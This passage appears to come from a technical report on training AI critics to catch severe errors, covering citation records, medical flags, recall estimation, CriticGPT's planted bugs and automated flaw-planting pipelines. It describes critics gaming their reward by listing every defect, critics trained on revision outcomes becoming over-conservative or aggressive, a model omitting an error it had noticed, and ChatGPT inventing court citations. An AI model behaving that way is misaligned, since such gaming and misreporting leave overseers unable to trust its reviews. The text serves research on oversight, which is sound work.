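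Court records can supply precise labels for invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The opposing lawyers and the judge had searched for the decisions and failed to find them, so the labels apply to particular citations. When a judge explains that a real decision doesn't support the argument it was cited for, the order also supplies an example of a misused citation, which is harder to detect than an invented one.

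A retraction is a less precise label, because it applies to a whole paper and may have nothing to do with its references. Someone still has to check the reference list. Conference records vary with how people compiled them. GPTZero's collection from NeurIPS papers, for example, probably leaves out fabricated references that its software doesn't recognise.

These records usually contain the finished text without the prompt. That is enough for a critic that checks references, but not for one that judges whether an answer met the user's request.

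### Medical harm and flagged conversations

A report of medical harm usually means someone suspected a treatment of hurting a patient. The patient may have done badly despite sound advice, or ignored the advice, and the report may omit what the chatbot wrote. Reviewers need the original conversation before using such a case, and they should judge it before learning the outcome, since knowing that a patient died makes almost any advice look worse.

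Flagged conversations include the answer, but a user who presses the "bad response" button may be objecting to its tone or to a refusal. A user who asks about a dose generally can't tell that the answer is ten times too high. Flags are more informative when the user has since learned more, for example when they return to say that a pharmacist refused the prescription. Developers could search logs for such corrections and ask physicians to review the earlier answer. There seems to be no audit of these flags comparable to the work on vulnerability labels, so it is safest not to treat a flag as a label until someone has reviewed the conversation. Normally only the company that runs the chatbot has the logs, and privacy rules may limit how it can use them.

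### The errors that a search leaves out

All these methods favour errors that people or tools could already recognise. A search for code that tests how a path starts would find the matching-prefix flaw in the "/safedir" function, but could miss differently written code that allows the same attack through a symbolic link. A filter for doses would not find omitted tests, although omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study. Incident records are also biased towards harm that was quick, visible and easy to trace to its cause.

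Using an existing critic to rank cases for expert review can reinforce its blind spots over time. The critic trains on the cases it helped to find and gets better at recognising similar ones, but errors that it always scores low never reach an expert. If the test cases come from the same ranking, its measured recall rises even though it still misses those errors.

Random checks of the unflagged answers can reveal how much a search misses. Suppose that a critic flags 2,000 of 100,000 answers and experts confirm 150 severe errors among them. They then read 1,000 of the other 98,000 at random and find 2 more. At that rate, the unflagged answers contain about $98{,}000 \times 2/1{,}000 = 196$ severe errors, so the search found

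$$\frac{150}{150+196} \approx 43\%$$

of the total. With only 2 errors to go on, this estimate is very rough, and a 95% interval runs from about 17% to 86%. If reviewers themselves overlook errors in the random check, the true figure is lower still.

Reviewers can narrow the interval by checking more of the answers that the critic scored just below the cut-off, where missed errors are most likely, as long as they also check some of the lowest-scored answers. Each error they find counts as $1/\pi$ errors in the estimate, where $\pi$ is the probability that the answer was chosen for checking.

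Comparing two separate searches gives another estimate of the total number of errors. Suppose one search finds 60 errors and another finds 80, with 40 in common. The second search found two-thirds of the first one's errors. If it also found two-thirds of all errors, the total is 120. But both searches probably tend to find the same easy errors, in which case the real total is higher.

None of this works well for a single very rare kind of error, because a random check of practical size will probably find no cases even if the filter misses all of them. Random checks can show that a search misses many severe errors overall, but they seldom show which rare kinds it misses.

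### How few real cases can help

Habib and Pradel (2019), in *Neural Bug Finding*, are an encouraging early source on small training sets. They trained small neural networks to recognise 20 kinds of programming mistake in Java, one network per kind, and concluded that as few as 77 examples could be enough. The 77 examples were of a mistake in which a program waits for a signal without rechecking afterwards whether it may proceed. The researchers trained on 80% of them, or about 62, and tested on the rest. The results depended heavily on the mix of faulty and sound code:

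| Training mix | Test mix | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half faulty | Half faulty | 90% | 100% |
| Half faulty | Natural proportions | 0.3% | 97% |
| Natural proportions | Natural proportions | 83% | 49% |

Only the first row supports the claim that precision and recall both exceeded 77%, and it assumes that half the functions have the same rare mistake, which doesn't happen in real code review. In the second row, the network would have raised more than 5,000 warnings to find about 15 cases. The third row is the most useful result because the network finds half the cases of a rare mistake with few false alarms.

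The number of examples predicted success poorly. Recall at natural proportions was 83% with 204 examples of another mistake, but zero with 80 examples of a third. The successful networks often relied on a telltale sequence of words in the code. The labels also came from Error Prone, Google's rule-based bug finder, so the networks were imitating a program that could already detect these mistakes. A tenfold dosing error has no telltale wording, so a network might learn much less from 77 examples of it.

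Larger pretrained models still performed poorly in Ding and colleagues' experiments. PrimeVul's training set has 5,574 vulnerable functions and the dataset covers 140 kinds of weakness, an average of about 40 training examples per kind. After fine-tuning on it, StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 18%. It correctly judged both a vulnerable function and its repaired version in only 2.3% of pairs. It was given each function without the surrounding program, and it is far weaker than the models that now find flaws unaided. For a current model, a few dozen real cases may be more useful for setting the threshold at which the critic reports an error, or as patterns for planted flaws, than as the whole training set.

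### Keeping cases for testing

Developers also need real cases to find out whether training worked, whatever the critic trained on. If its true recall is $R$, the chance that it catches all of 20 independent test cases is $R^{20}$. This chance is 5% when

$$R = 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$$

If a critic catches all 20 of 20 cases, we can conclude only that its recall is above about 86%, with one-sided 95% confidence. With one miss, the bound drops to about 78%. To show 95% recall, a critic has to catch 59 out of 59 cases, and to show 99%, 299 out of 299.

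These bounds assume that the test cases are independent and typical of the errors the critic will be used to find. Ten copies of one flaw provide little more evidence than one copy, and cases that an earlier version of the critic ranked highly are probably easier to detect than average. The best test cases, which are also the hardest to collect, come from random checks and from incidents that people discovered without the critic's help.

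A developer with 77 real cases who sets aside 59 for testing has 18 left for training. Cross-validation lets the developer use every case for both. The developer divides the cases into, for example, five groups, keeping near-copies together, then trains five critics, each without one of the groups, and tests each critic on the group it hasn't seen. The combined score measures the training method more than any one critic, and it becomes too optimistic if the developer keeps adjusting the method to improve the score on the same 77 cases.

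## Flaws planted by people

Searching records finds only errors that have already happened and that someone noticed. Developers can instead pay people to insert errors into acceptable answers. The person who plants an error knows where it is, so the example comes with a label, and an example of a very rare error need not cost more than one of a common error. The main example of this method is OpenAI's CriticGPT, from June 2024. OpenAI has since moved on to a different kind of reviewer, but later work still judges critiques against something known in advance.

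### How OpenAI's contractors planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues started with Python code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. A contractor then worked through four steps:

1. Edit the code to introduce one or more subtle bugs.
2. Describe each bug as if it had turned up in a code review.
3. Run a critic on the edited code three times and check that it misses the bug at least once.
4. Compare four critiques of the edited code, three of them written by models and the fourth, the "gold" critique, made from the contractor's own descriptions.

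Suppose ChatGPT had solved the "/safedir" task correctly, by resolving symbolic links and comparing whole directory names. A contractor could replace the comparison with a test of whether the path starts with "/safedir", and note that an attacker can now open files in "/safedir_backup". The contractor could use the same procedure to change a dose from 20 mg to 200 mg, or to replace a real citation with an invented one.

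The third step is a mild filter. If the critic catches a bug with probability $c$ each time it runs, the bug passes with probability $1 - c^3$. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes in 87.5% of attempts, and one that it catches 90% of the time passes in 27%. The rule mainly removes bugs that the critic almost always finds. Contractors didn't always follow it, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find. OpenAI updated the critic twice during the months of data collection, so much of the data contains bugs chosen to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

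A stricter filter could have made training harder. If the critic catches a bug only 2% of the time, all three model critiques will miss it 94% of the time. The contractor still sees the gold critique, which describes the bug, so the reward model can still learn to prefer critiques that do. But reinforcement learning can't reward the critic for such a critique until the critic writes one itself.

The training set also included unedited answers, which had no reference flaw. The token totals and average lengths that McAleese and colleagues report imply about 7,300 edited answers and 5,700 unedited ones, a smaller majority than their text suggests.

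### Why a known flaw helps

A reference flaw changes what a rater can reward. Recall that $a$ is the probability that a rater recognises a true report as true, and $r$ the probability that the rater notices a severe error unaided. Take the earlier scoring rule, under which an accepted report earns 1 point and a rejected one loses 2, and add a loss of 2 if the rater notices that the critique missed a severe error. Reporting the error then beats staying silent by an average of

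$$a - 2(1-a) + 2r$$

For an obscure flaw with $a = 0.5$ and $r = 0.1$, the advantage of reporting it is $-0.3$ points, so training would teach the critic not to report it. If the rater has a description of the flaw, $a$ and $r$ are both close to 1 and the advantage is about 3 points.

The reference also makes ratings more consistent. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique had named the planted bug than on whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. Noisier ratings require more raters. If each rater picks the better of two critiques only 60% of the time, it takes a majority vote of about 40 independent raters to match the reliability of one rater who picks it 90% of the time.

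Planting flaws also puts a serious error in nearly every edited answer, whereas few answers in a random sample would have one. Because the contractors edited code written by ChatGPT, the rest of each answer still resembled what the critic would see in use. An existing collection of bugs in human-written programs would have resembled it less.

The benefit applies only to the planted flaw. ChatGPT's original code may contain another bug that the contractor hasn't noticed, and a critique that reports it may lose points for a "fake problem". Contractors also tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally preferred a model's critique.

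### Results on planted and natural bugs

OpenAI tested CriticGPT on two sets of bugs. The "human inserted" bugs came from the planting procedure, but the critic had not trained on them. The "human detected" bugs were natural errors in ChatGPT's code that an earlier rater had noticed and described.

Raters preferred model critiques of code with inserted bugs to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it applies only to the kind of bug that CriticGPT had trained on.

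The advantage was smaller on detected bugs, where raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. The published margins are 69% confidence intervals, which are about half as wide as the usual 95% ones. A 95% interval for the first figure would run from about 58% to 67%, still clearly above an even split.

A preference doesn't show that the critic found more errors. On detected bugs, CriticGPT without the search procedure described below could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, meaning it more often left out a severe problem. McAleese and colleagues suggest this was because it had become more cautious about making claims and because OpenAI had trained it with less compute than ChatGPT. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on detected bugs.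 This is their clearest evidence that training on planted bugs helped with natural ones.

The researchers also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unedited code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and detected bugs. This suggests that planting bugs was important, but GPT-4 did the grading, and the researchers didn't confirm the result with human raters. They suspect these critics did worse because inconsistent ratings produced a worse reward model. They don't say whether the critics with and without planted bugs had the same amount of training data, so quantity may explain part of the difference.

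Both test sets leave out natural errors that people miss. The re-review of "flawless" ChatGPT answers comes closest to covering them. When CriticGPT flagged a problem in an answer, reviewers confirmed one that substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time, compared with 6% of answers marked down by a second rater who saw no critique. Most of these answers weren't code, so some of what the critic had learned carried over to tasks it wasn't trained on. But the reviewers had read the critique first, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem that a model has invented. Some of the 24% may be false alarms.

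### Finding more bugs and inventing more problems

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also nitpicks and invented problems. Models that invented more problems also tended to catch more real bugs. Rewarding a critic only for naming the planted bug would probably teach it to list every conceivable defect. OpenAI instead trained CriticGPT on the overall rating and told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise.

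To adjust this balance after training, McAleese and colleagues developed a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. The critic has to begin by quoting a passage from the answer, and then writes four alternative comments. The reward model picks the best two, and the critic continues each of them in four ways, again starting with a quoted passage. After four rounds there are $4 + 3 \times 8 = 28$ critiques. The procedure returns the critique $x$ with the highest value of

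$$R(x) + \lambda h(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is the reward model's score, $h(x)$ is the number of passages with comments, and $\lambda$ sets how much each extra comment is worth. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. The longer one wins if $\lambda$ is greater than 0.2.

OpenAI tried four values of $\lambda$, which gave averages of two to five comments per critique, and used four comments for most of its results. The search made critiques more comprehensive on both inserted and detected bugs, but it can't find an error that none of the 28 critiques mentions. The reward model that picks among the critiques was also trained largely on planted bugs, so it might give a low score to a correct report of an unfamiliar kind of error and leave it out.

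Nobody knows which setting would produce the best training data for ChatGPT. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect ratings and train again for each setting, which it considered too expensive.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and less often added new ones. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than those of contractors working alone. Raters preferred the assisted critiques to the unassisted ones 60.4% of the time on detected bugs.

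### How planted bugs differed from natural ones

The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the detected ones and harder for people to find. This is partly an advantage for training on severe errors, because the detected set contains only bugs that a rater had already caught. But the two sets also contained different kinds of error. Relative to ChatGPT, CriticGPT without the search did better on inserted bugs than on detected ones, which fits its tendency to leave out error types that were rare among the inserted bugs. Training had improved the critic most on the kinds of mistakes that contractors chose to insert. McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted bugs and natural model errors as a key limitation.

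Another worry is that a critic might detect the editing instead of the bug, for example if a contractor's style differs from ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. Small classifiers did poorly, so the edits left no obvious trace. Larger ones did better, but they could have detected either the bugs or the editing. The critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, so they must have used more than the cues that classifier had learned.

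Another experiment in the same work tested critics on hard natural errors. The researchers sampled many ChatGPT solutions to difficult competition problems and used test suites to find pairs in which one passed and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which solution was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early critic didn't help them significantly, and McAleese and colleagues report that the critics couldn't spot the bugs. The critic worked without the search, and the researchers hadn't explored giving it more compute. Still, the result shows that a critic's success on subtle planted bugs doesn't guarantee that it will catch subtle natural ones.

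The code in the main tests was also short, and each planted bug was in one place. Real bugs can depend on several files or on many lines that look harmless on their own. CriticGPT's developers did not study such cases.

### Critic training since CriticGPT

By December 2025, OpenAI had replaced this approach for practical code review. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. The reviewer they trained as part of GPT-5-Codex can read the whole code repository and run the code. With these abilities, a GPT-5 reviewer found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further. They don't mention planted bugs.

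It does describe a new source of evidence, which is how developers respond to the reviewer's comments. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of them. A code author is often better placed than a hired rater to judge a comment. Trębacz, who worked on both systems, said in a talk that even very experienced engineers found it hard to assess comments on code they didn't maintain, and that she had once needed an hour to discover that the reviewer was right about her own code. She suggested using developers' reactions as a further training signal. However, developers can only react to errors that the reviewer reported, so their reactions can't replace reference flaws for teaching the reviewer about errors it misses.

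Other researchers still use a reference, but take it from critiques that people wrote about existing answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains models that explain their reasoning before choosing the better of two answers. It rewards them for choosing correctly and for how closely their explanation matches a human critique, measured with an F1 score. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did better with this reward than with a reward for the choice alone. The method is risky for severe errors because an explanation that reports an error the human reviewer overlooked will match the reference less well and may receive a lower reward.

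Human critiques are also expensive to collect. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts evaluation criteria from them and trains a second model to apply the criteria to data that has only a final verdict. It reports consistent gains on seven benchmarks. This method can apply what reviewers noticed to far more examples, but the criteria probably won't cover a kind of error that no reviewer mentioned.

When programs have tests, a person doesn't need to supply the reference. *ExecuCritic* (2026) bases the critic's reward on the results of running the code. On 250 programming problems, its critic reduced the remaining failures in all seven bug categories, with runtime exceptions falling by 28%. The method requires an executable test for every training task, so it can't be used for most medical advice and literature reviews.

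Rewarding a critic only for the effect of its critique can also go wrong. *Critique-RL* (2025) had a second model revise its answer after reading the critique, and calculated the critic's reward from the answers before and after the revision. Some critics became too conservative and encouraged the second model to keep wrong answers, while others became too aggressive and caused it to change correct answers to wrong ones. The researchers concluded that this indirect signal was not enough on its own.

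### Planted flaws outside code

Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws two years before CriticGPT, mainly for testing. They asked people to write summaries with clear errors that would take a reader a long time to find. Some summaries contradicted a detail that was hard to find in the text, and others left out something important. The writers aimed for severe flaws of different kinds, then wrote the critique a careful reader should make, usually one per summary.

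Other people then looked for flaws in these summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. Those who worked alone found the intended flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for those who had the critiques. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

People who see many critiques may report more flaws simply because they accept false ones. The writers of the misleading summaries knew which flaw they had intended, so they checked whether each reader had found it and judged the other critiques as well. They considered 71% of critiques valid when readers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra critiques weren't mainly false alarms.

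This critic had learned by imitating human critiques, mostly of summaries written by models. The experiment is therefore evidence that a critic trained largely on natural errors can help people find planted ones. It doesn't test whether a critic trained on planted flaws can help people find natural errors, which is what a developer who trains on planted flaws needs to know.

A more recent collection covers harder subjects. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets of correct and flawed solutions in which experts checked the answers or marked the errors. The datasets obtained their flaws in different ways, and only one relies mainly on flaws written by people:

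| Dataset | Source of the flawed material | Usable items |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Models' solutions to medical exam questions selected adversarially | 222 of 319 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Expert-written solutions to difficult science questions | 382 of 396 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Model-written, step-by-step solutions to questions about theorems | 190 of 190 |
| Python650 | Models' arguments for and against proposed programs | 1,266 of 1,296 |
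| CELS | Models' solutions in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, marked sentence by sentence | 372 of 452 |

When the flaws didn't come from adversarial selection, the researchers generally prompted models to introduce them. Experts then reviewed the results and sometimes improved or rewrote them. The collection therefore mixes elicited errors with flaws planted by models and by people, so a critic's average score across it would not show how well the critic handles any one type.

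Experts judged almost all of the GPQA Diamond Plus items usable, but only 70% of the medical ones. Some of this gap may come from the subject matter, and some from the difference between designing a flaw to be clear and trying to establish afterwards what went wrong.

For most of the datasets in the collection, Recchia and colleagues tested both whether a critic recognised a flawed solution and whether it identified the same error as the expert. The second test is stricter. If the real problem with a treatment plan is the dose, a critic that calls the plan flawed because of a harmless abbreviation would pass only the first test. An extended version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), reports that experts outperformed the best models on some of the tasks. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the comparison is weak evidence about current critics.

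### Cost, expertise and habits

Planting errors takes much less work than random sampling when the error is rare. OpenAI hasn't published how long a contractor took to plant and check a bug. If it took 50 minutes, the same as writing a critique, 500 examples would take about 420 hours. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, random sampling would take about 8.3 million hours, by the earlier estimate. All 7,300 edited answers would take about 6,100 hours, or three working years, not counting time spent comparing critiques. OpenAI also had more experienced contractors recheck a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks.

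Each example costs more in fields where the necessary experts are scarce. Anyone can add a zero to a dose, but it takes a clinician to know whether the new dose would kill the patient or only waste medicine. Omissions are easy to plant by deleting a sentence, but someone has to know that the missing test or warning was essential for this patient. If they are wrong, the reference is false, and training rewards the critic for reporting a harmless change as a severe error.

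People also tend to plant the mistakes that come to mind. A programmer might repeatedly reverse a comparison or start counting from the wrong number, but seldom think of a flaw that depends on how two libraries handle the same file name. Planting therefore gives a critic too few examples of the flaws that contractors rarely think of, much as random sampling gives it too few of the errors that the model rarely makes. If one planted bug in 5,000 is of a particular kind, a set of 7,300 contains one or two examples on average and has a 23% chance of containing none. CriticGPT overlooks uncommon error types, which suggests that this is a problem in practice.

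Developers can get more examples of rare flaws by assigning contractors the type of flaw to plant. A list of 100 types drawn from incident records and vulnerability databases, spread evenly over 7,300 answers, would give 73 examples of each. Contractors could also copy the pattern of a real case into new answers, which would make better use of the few natural examples. The list would still leave out errors that nobody has recorded, and 73 versions of one pattern may teach the critic only that pattern.

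The 1-in-3 check doesn't solve the problem either. It favours flaws that the current critic misses, but contractors can satisfy it by making a familiar mistake harder to see instead of thinking of a new one. McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to plant the flaws, expecting the results to resemble ordinary model output more closely. But Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) argue in *BugPilot* that bugs made on purpose often differ from accidental ones, even when a model makes them.

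## Flaws planted by programs and language models

Programs and language models can plant flaws much faster than people. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes BugFarm, a tool that alters a piece of code in about nine seconds. At that speed, 500 examples would take about 75 minutes, compared with the 420 hours estimated for contractors. Most of the remaining work is checking which edits are real flaws.

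### The planting pipeline

Most of these methods follow some version of five steps:

1. Choose an answer that is sound, as far as anyone knows.
2. Choose a type of flaw from a list, and check that the answer leaves room for it.
3. Edit the answer to introduce the flaw, changing as little else as possible.
4. Confirm that the edit makes the answer harmful and not merely different.
5. Keep the original as a matched negative, meaning a sound example that differs from the flawed one only in the flaw.

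*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied all five steps to medical answers written by OpenAI's o3. Its list has 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications, omissions and invented evidence. Two models judged which types could apply to each answer, and an error was planted only if both agreed. Another model then made the edit and declared what it had changed. A program checked that the edit stayed within set limits and matched the declaration. A further model checked that the error was present, that it could affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read fluently. The researchers retried a failed edit once and discarded it if it failed again.

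Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, then examined 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of pairs, and most of the disagreement was about four types of error, including overconfidence and unnecessary referrals to emergency care. They agreed strongly that wrong doses could change treatment.

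### The three running examples

For the file-access example, a program can both make the edit and confirm the harm. A rule makes the contractor's replacement, leaving only a test of whether the path starts with "/safedir". A script then creates "/safedir_backup/keys.txt" and tries to open it with both versions. If the original blocks access and the edited version returns the file, the flaw is real. The script should also run the ordinary tests, since a function that fails on every path would be too easy to catch. Testing for "/safedir/", with a closing slash, looks almost identical to the flawed version but is safe here, because the backup directory's path doesn't start that way. A model judging edits by appearance might accept both as flaws.

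In the dosing example, a rule multiplies a dose by ten. If the answer also says that five daily doses of 20 mg total 100 mg, the edit has to change the total to 1,000 mg. Otherwise the critic can find the error by arithmetic, without any medical knowledge. A program can compare the new dose with a table of maximum doses, but clinicians should review at least a sample.

One way to plant a citation error is to invent a source. A model replaces a real reference with a plausible title, authors and year, and a program confirms that no catalogue lists it. A critic that can search catalogues will find the error by looking up the reference, but one without search can learn only which references sound unlikely, and may start rejecting real ones. Farrow and colleagues saw this when they told a grading model to look for invented evidence. The model caught 90.6% of the planted cases but also frequently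 flagged real evidence, particularly studies published after its training data ended.

A developer can create a mismatch between a claim and a real source by changing the claim and keeping the citation, for example by changing "reduced symptoms" to "reduced deaths". A person or model must then read the source to confirm that it supports the original sentence but not the edited one. Replacing the citation with another real paper on the same topic is riskier, because that paper may also support the claim. The critic needs access to the source during training, or it will learn to guess.

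### What matched pairs add

Both versions in a pair have the same topic and nearly the same length and style, so a critic can't tell them apart by reacting to any of these. Pairs also give a simple measure. If a critic scores every answer in $N$ pairs, its paired accuracy is

$$\frac{W + T/2}{N}$$

where $W$ is the number of pairs in which the sound version gets the higher score and $T$ is the number of ties. Guessing gives 0.5.

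Farrow and colleagues used this measure on models that grade medical answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. On HealthBench, a benchmark whose criteria come from clinicians, paired accuracy was only 0.599, and ties were the most common result. Wrong doses were among the errors that the rubrics detected least well, because the criteria rarely mentioned the number that the edit had changed. Some developers use rubric scores as training rewards, and such training wouldn't penalise these errors.

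If a training set contains only pairs, half of its examples are flawed, a far higher proportion than in real use. A critic trained on it can raise a large number of false alarms, as Habib and Pradel's bug finders did. Developers can reduce these false alarms by adding many unedited answers.

Pairs usually contain a single flaw, but real work may contain several. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a model plant one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities in each file of a large set. Llama-3.3-70B found 94.4% of the vulnerabilities in C files with one, but only 46.4% in files with nine. A critic trained only on single flaws could learn to stop after finding one, so some training examples should contain several.

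### Training and testing critics in medicine and science

*EviGen* (2026) describes a critic for medical reasoning, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on planted errors. GPT-4o-mini altered individual reasoning steps to contain one of five types of error. The critic learned to give, after each step, a probability that the step was correct and a probability for each type of error. These probabilities can show a clinician which step looks wrong and why.

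*MedPRMBench* (2026) tests critics of this kind on 13,000 chains of medical reasoning. Half of the chains contain planted errors, drawn from 14 types that physicians reviewed. One verifier was weakest on missed prerequisites and missed safety checks. Both are omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study.

Scientific papers are harder to check because an error may conflict with something many pages away. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes planting contradictions in manuscripts automatically, with control over their type and severity. The errors are new, so a critic can't look them up online as it might for a paper with a public retraction notice. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter reviewing model on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The model mentioned 27% of the errors in its reviews, compared with 21% for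 a system that used a 397-billion-parameter model. For some of the errors it failed to mention, the smaller model had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the final review. Training data for such a critic would need to reward reporting the error as well as noticing it.

### Rule-based and model-written edits

A rule makes the same kind of edit every time, so the developer knows exactly what changed. But a rule that picks replacements at random often produces mistakes that no programmer would make. Richter and Wehrheim (2021), in *DeepMutants*, measured how much this matters. They trained small neural networks to recognise code in which an operator, such as "less than" or "plus", was wrong. One network learned from weak edits, which replaced the operator with any other at random. Another learned from stronger edits, which followed more careful rules from software testing,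 such as replacing one comparison with another. Both then judged weak edits, strong edits, and real bugs alongside their repaired versions:

| Training edits | Accuracy on weak edits | Accuracy on strong edits | Accuracy on real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 89.0% | 66.5% | 53.9% |
| Strong | 70.2% | 73.4% | 59.7% |

Each network beat the other on the kind of edit it had trained on. The network trained on weak edits scored 89% on weak edits but did little better than chance on real bugs. Training on stronger edits raised accuracy on real bugs by 5.8 percentage points, but the real test set had only 284 examples, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

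Richter and Wehrheim also had a small language model choose the replacements. The program hid one element of the code, such as a variable name, and the language model proposed a different element likely to appear there. They trained the language model alongside the detector, so its replacements became more plausible over time, but they didn't reward it for fooling the detector.

This helped most with real bugs in which a programmer had used the wrong variable. A detector trained on the model's edits located 32.5% of them, compared with 18.5% to 21.5% for the same kind of detector trained on random replacements. Further training on two million rule-based examples raised its score for locating planted bugs from 48.5% to 85.1% but lowered its score on the real ones to 24.5%. A developer who tested only on planted bugs would have thought the detector was improving. For wrong operators, however,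 the further training raised the score on real bugs from 43.3% to 48.1%.

These networks were tiny by current standards, and every bug was a single wrong element. Large language models can change several statements at once. BugFarm prompts one to edit the statements that contribute least to another model's internal representation of the code. An automatic repair model fixed 28% of the resulting bugs, compared with 36% and 49% for two older tools. However, BugFarm chooses these statements because they receive little attention from a model, so its bugs may be hard to detect without resembling the ones programmers make.

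### Asking for a bug or for a feature

Sonwane and colleagues tested whether a coding agent produces better bugs by accident than on request. Their agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and worked in copies of 128 Python projects. In one condition, they told it to introduce a subtle bug that would make an existing test fail. In the other, they told it to add a feature of its own choice, with related changes in at least two files, without breaking anything. If a test failed anyway, they kept the broken project, and a model wrote a bug report from the test's output. These failures were unintentional, so they are closer to natural errors than to planted flaws.

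The researchers compared both sets with two existing collections. R2E-Gym undoes real changes that people made to code. SWE-smith uses rules, has models rewrite single functions, and has models reverse earlier changes. The table shows how often agents running on three models fixed the bugs:

| Model | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith | Asked for a bug | Asked for a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
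| GPT-5 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

Sonwane and colleagues say the feature bugs were the hardest for all three models, but GPT-4o fixed fewer of the deliberate bugs. A low fix rate can also mean that the task is faulty. In one of their published examples, the test fails because the agent improved the colour contrast of a display style, and the test's message contains congratulations for the developer. In another, the test fails because the agent added a new module, which changed a list that the test requires to stay the same. A critic shouldn't learn to report either change as a severe error.

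A language model sorted the bugs into ten types. SWE-smith's bugs were mostly faulty logic or conditions. The deliberate bugs were mostly errors in tracking a program's state or unintended changes to shared data. The feature bugs were spread most evenly across the types, and their distribution was closest to those of R2E-Gym and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real GitHub issues.

The wording of the prompt for deliberate bugs may explain much of this difference. It suggested five kinds, all of which involved changing or sharing a program's state. The agent mostly produced those kinds, so the comparison doesn't show that deliberate bugs always lack variety. Choosing a different type from a long list for each prompt might have worked much better.

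The feature bugs look much less natural in size. Their patches averaged 4,376 tokens across 4.2 files, and about half of the added lines were documentation. Patches in SWE-bench Verified averaged 394 tokens across 1.2 files. The comparison is imperfect because the SWE-bench patches come from repairs, and a real change that introduces a bug can be much larger than its repair. Still, the deliberate bugs averaged 435 tokens across 1.3 files, which is far closer to the SWE-bench patches.

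To measure the value for training, the researchers first trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,621 successful repairs from the two existing collections. They then added 1,200 repairs from one source at a time and tested the model on SWE-bench Verified:

| Added repairs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Asked for a bug | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7% |
| Asked for a feature | 51.9% |

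Adding the feature bugs raised the score by about two percentage points, or ten tasks out of 500, which was about six tasks more than the reversed human changes achieved. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the same step lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, although reinforcement learning on the feature bugs raised it to 42.2%. The paper's summary says that feature bugs did better with half the data, but it gives the size of the comparison set as 3,000 bugs in one place and 2,300 training runs in another. All the added sets in the table above were the same size.

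All of this concerns models that fix bugs after reading a report of the symptoms, whereas a critic has to notice the bug without one. The feature method also gives a critic weaker labels, because a failing test shows that something in a 400-line change is wrong but not which line. It keeps only bugs that existing tests catch, so it would miss the "/safedir" flaw unless the project already had a test for neighbouring directories. Sonwane and colleagues add that the method may become less effective as agents get better at adding features without breaking anything. Bugs would then be scarce, as they are in random sampling.

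### Edits that do no harm

Many automatic edits fail to produce a flaw. Ibrahimzada and colleagues used three tools to generate more than 1.9 million altered pieces of code and obtained about 435,000 confirmed bugs, or fewer than one in four. An unconfirmed edit may leave the program's behaviour unchanged or contain a bug that the tests don't reach. Labelling every unconfirmed edit as a flaw would teach a critic to complain about sound code.

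Running the code is the best check where possible. Elsewhere, developers must rely on a second model and a sample of human reviews. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to plant errors in machine-learning papers. An automatic filter rejected fewer than 1% of the errors as invalid. People later examined 59 errors from each model that had passed all the filters, and judged 6 of Gemini's and 2 of GPT-5's invalid. Most of the invalid edits restated an assumption or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had.

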